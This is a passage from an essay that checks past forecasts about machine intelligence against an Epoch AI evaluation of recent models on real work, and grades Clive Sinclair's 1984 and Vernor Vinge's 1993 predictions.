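Checkable software tasks are also a small and favourable sample of what people do for a living. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Two models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's standard is probably higher than most employers', and its work is unusual, so machines might still be able to do most office jobs acceptably. But the results make it hard to say that machines surpass people at most paid work, and the verdict on that reading is Open.

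If he meant all intellectual work, which is Good's standard, the verdict is again Open, because the models Epoch tested did worse than its staff on several kinds of task. More proofs of famous conjectures wouldn't change this verdict.

### Sinclair and Vinge

Two of Berry's contemporaries did give dates. Clive Sinclair, the British inventor whose company made home computers, told a group in the US Congress in 1984 that people would be able to assemble a machine as complex as the human brain in perhaps 10 or 20 years, or between 1994 and 2004. He estimated that the brain had 10 billion cells with perhaps a thousand connections each, or 10 trillion connections in all. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2002, had about 80 trillion bits of memory. If one bit counts as one connection, Sinclair's forecast came true two years before his later date.

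Counting one bit as one connection is doubtful, because a connection in the brain can vary in strength and does some processing itself, while a bit of memory only stores a 0 or a 1. Sinclair didn't say how to measure complexity, so the forecast is Too vague to judge. He distinguished complexity from intelligence, though, and said making such a machine intelligent might take much longer. He expected machines to rival and then surpass people within decades, not centuries, and that forecast is Open.

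Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, was more exact. In a 1993 paper for a NASA conference, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away, so the forecast is Open. It now looks more likely to come true than it did for most of the time since 1993. It is also easier to fulfil than a forecast about machines alone, because Vinge would also have counted people whose intelligence had been raised by biology or by a close link with computers.

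Vinge said he named years so that his prediction couldn't keep moving into the future. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for the past thirty years. Huntbach had made much the same complaint about AI forecasts in 1988, but in his reply Berry didn't name a year by which anything would happen.
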